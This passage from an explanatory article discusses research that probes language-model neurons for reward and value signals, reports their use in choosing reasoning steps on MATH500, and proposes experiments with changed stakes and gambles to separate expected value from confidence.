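General damage to the model could produce the same pattern. If the intervention gave the model a 3.4% chance of a ruinous error at each step, it would get through a 20-step solution only about half the time but would recall a one-step fact almost every time. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and note that probes trained on different data might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Removing such neurons could disrupt a model whether or not they carry information about reward.

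The researchers also looked for dopamine neurons, named after brain cells whose activity reflects the difference between expected and actual reward. They divided solutions into paragraphs, estimated the chance of success after each paragraph by sampling continuations, and trained a second probe to predict the change in that chance. Again, a small share of the neurons was enough to make the prediction. They used only changes larger than 0.3, which makes the task easier than judging ordinary steps.

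The probe's predictions were still useful. When a model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe rated highest, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models. Choosing candidates at random gave 66.1%, and the best alternative method gave 67.3%. Choosing by the log-ratio between the trained model and its base model gave 63.5%. In theory, this log-ratio measures the advantage of a step if the trained model is an optimal policy, so the result suggests that the trained models were far from optimal.

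### Telling expected value from confidence

Because the only rewards were 1 and 0, expected reward was the same as the chance of being correct. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a signal for expected value from a signal for confidence. The measure of success also depends only on how the predictions rank questions, so it can't show whether the predictions are calibrated.

Changing the stakes would distinguish a confidence signal from a value signal. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering a question correctly, and we tell it that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Its expected reward is 7. If a wrong answer instead loses 20 points, the expected reward falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, although the chance of being correct hasn't changed. If the model still has to answer, a value signal should fall and a confidence signal should stay the same.

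Researchers could find out which statistic the signal tracks by using gambles that don't depend on the model knowing an answer. If the signal tracks the mean, it should be the same for a one-in-ten chance of 10 points as for a guaranteed 1 point. But if researchers train a probe on the expected rewards of gambles, the probe may learn to calculate them itself from probabilities and prizes that the model stores but doesn't combine.

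A safer method is to train the probe only on outcomes that are certain to happen, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their utility probes, and then apply it to lotteries. Suppose the probe reads 2 for one outcome and 0 for another. A reading of 1 for an even chance of either would be weak evidence that the model weights outcomes by their probability, because mentioning both outcomes might mix their activations equally. A reading near 1.8 when the better outcome has a 90% chance, and near 0.2 when it has a 10% chance, would be much harder to explain without such weighting. Researchers could then raise or lower the signal and check whether the model's choices between gambles change to match.
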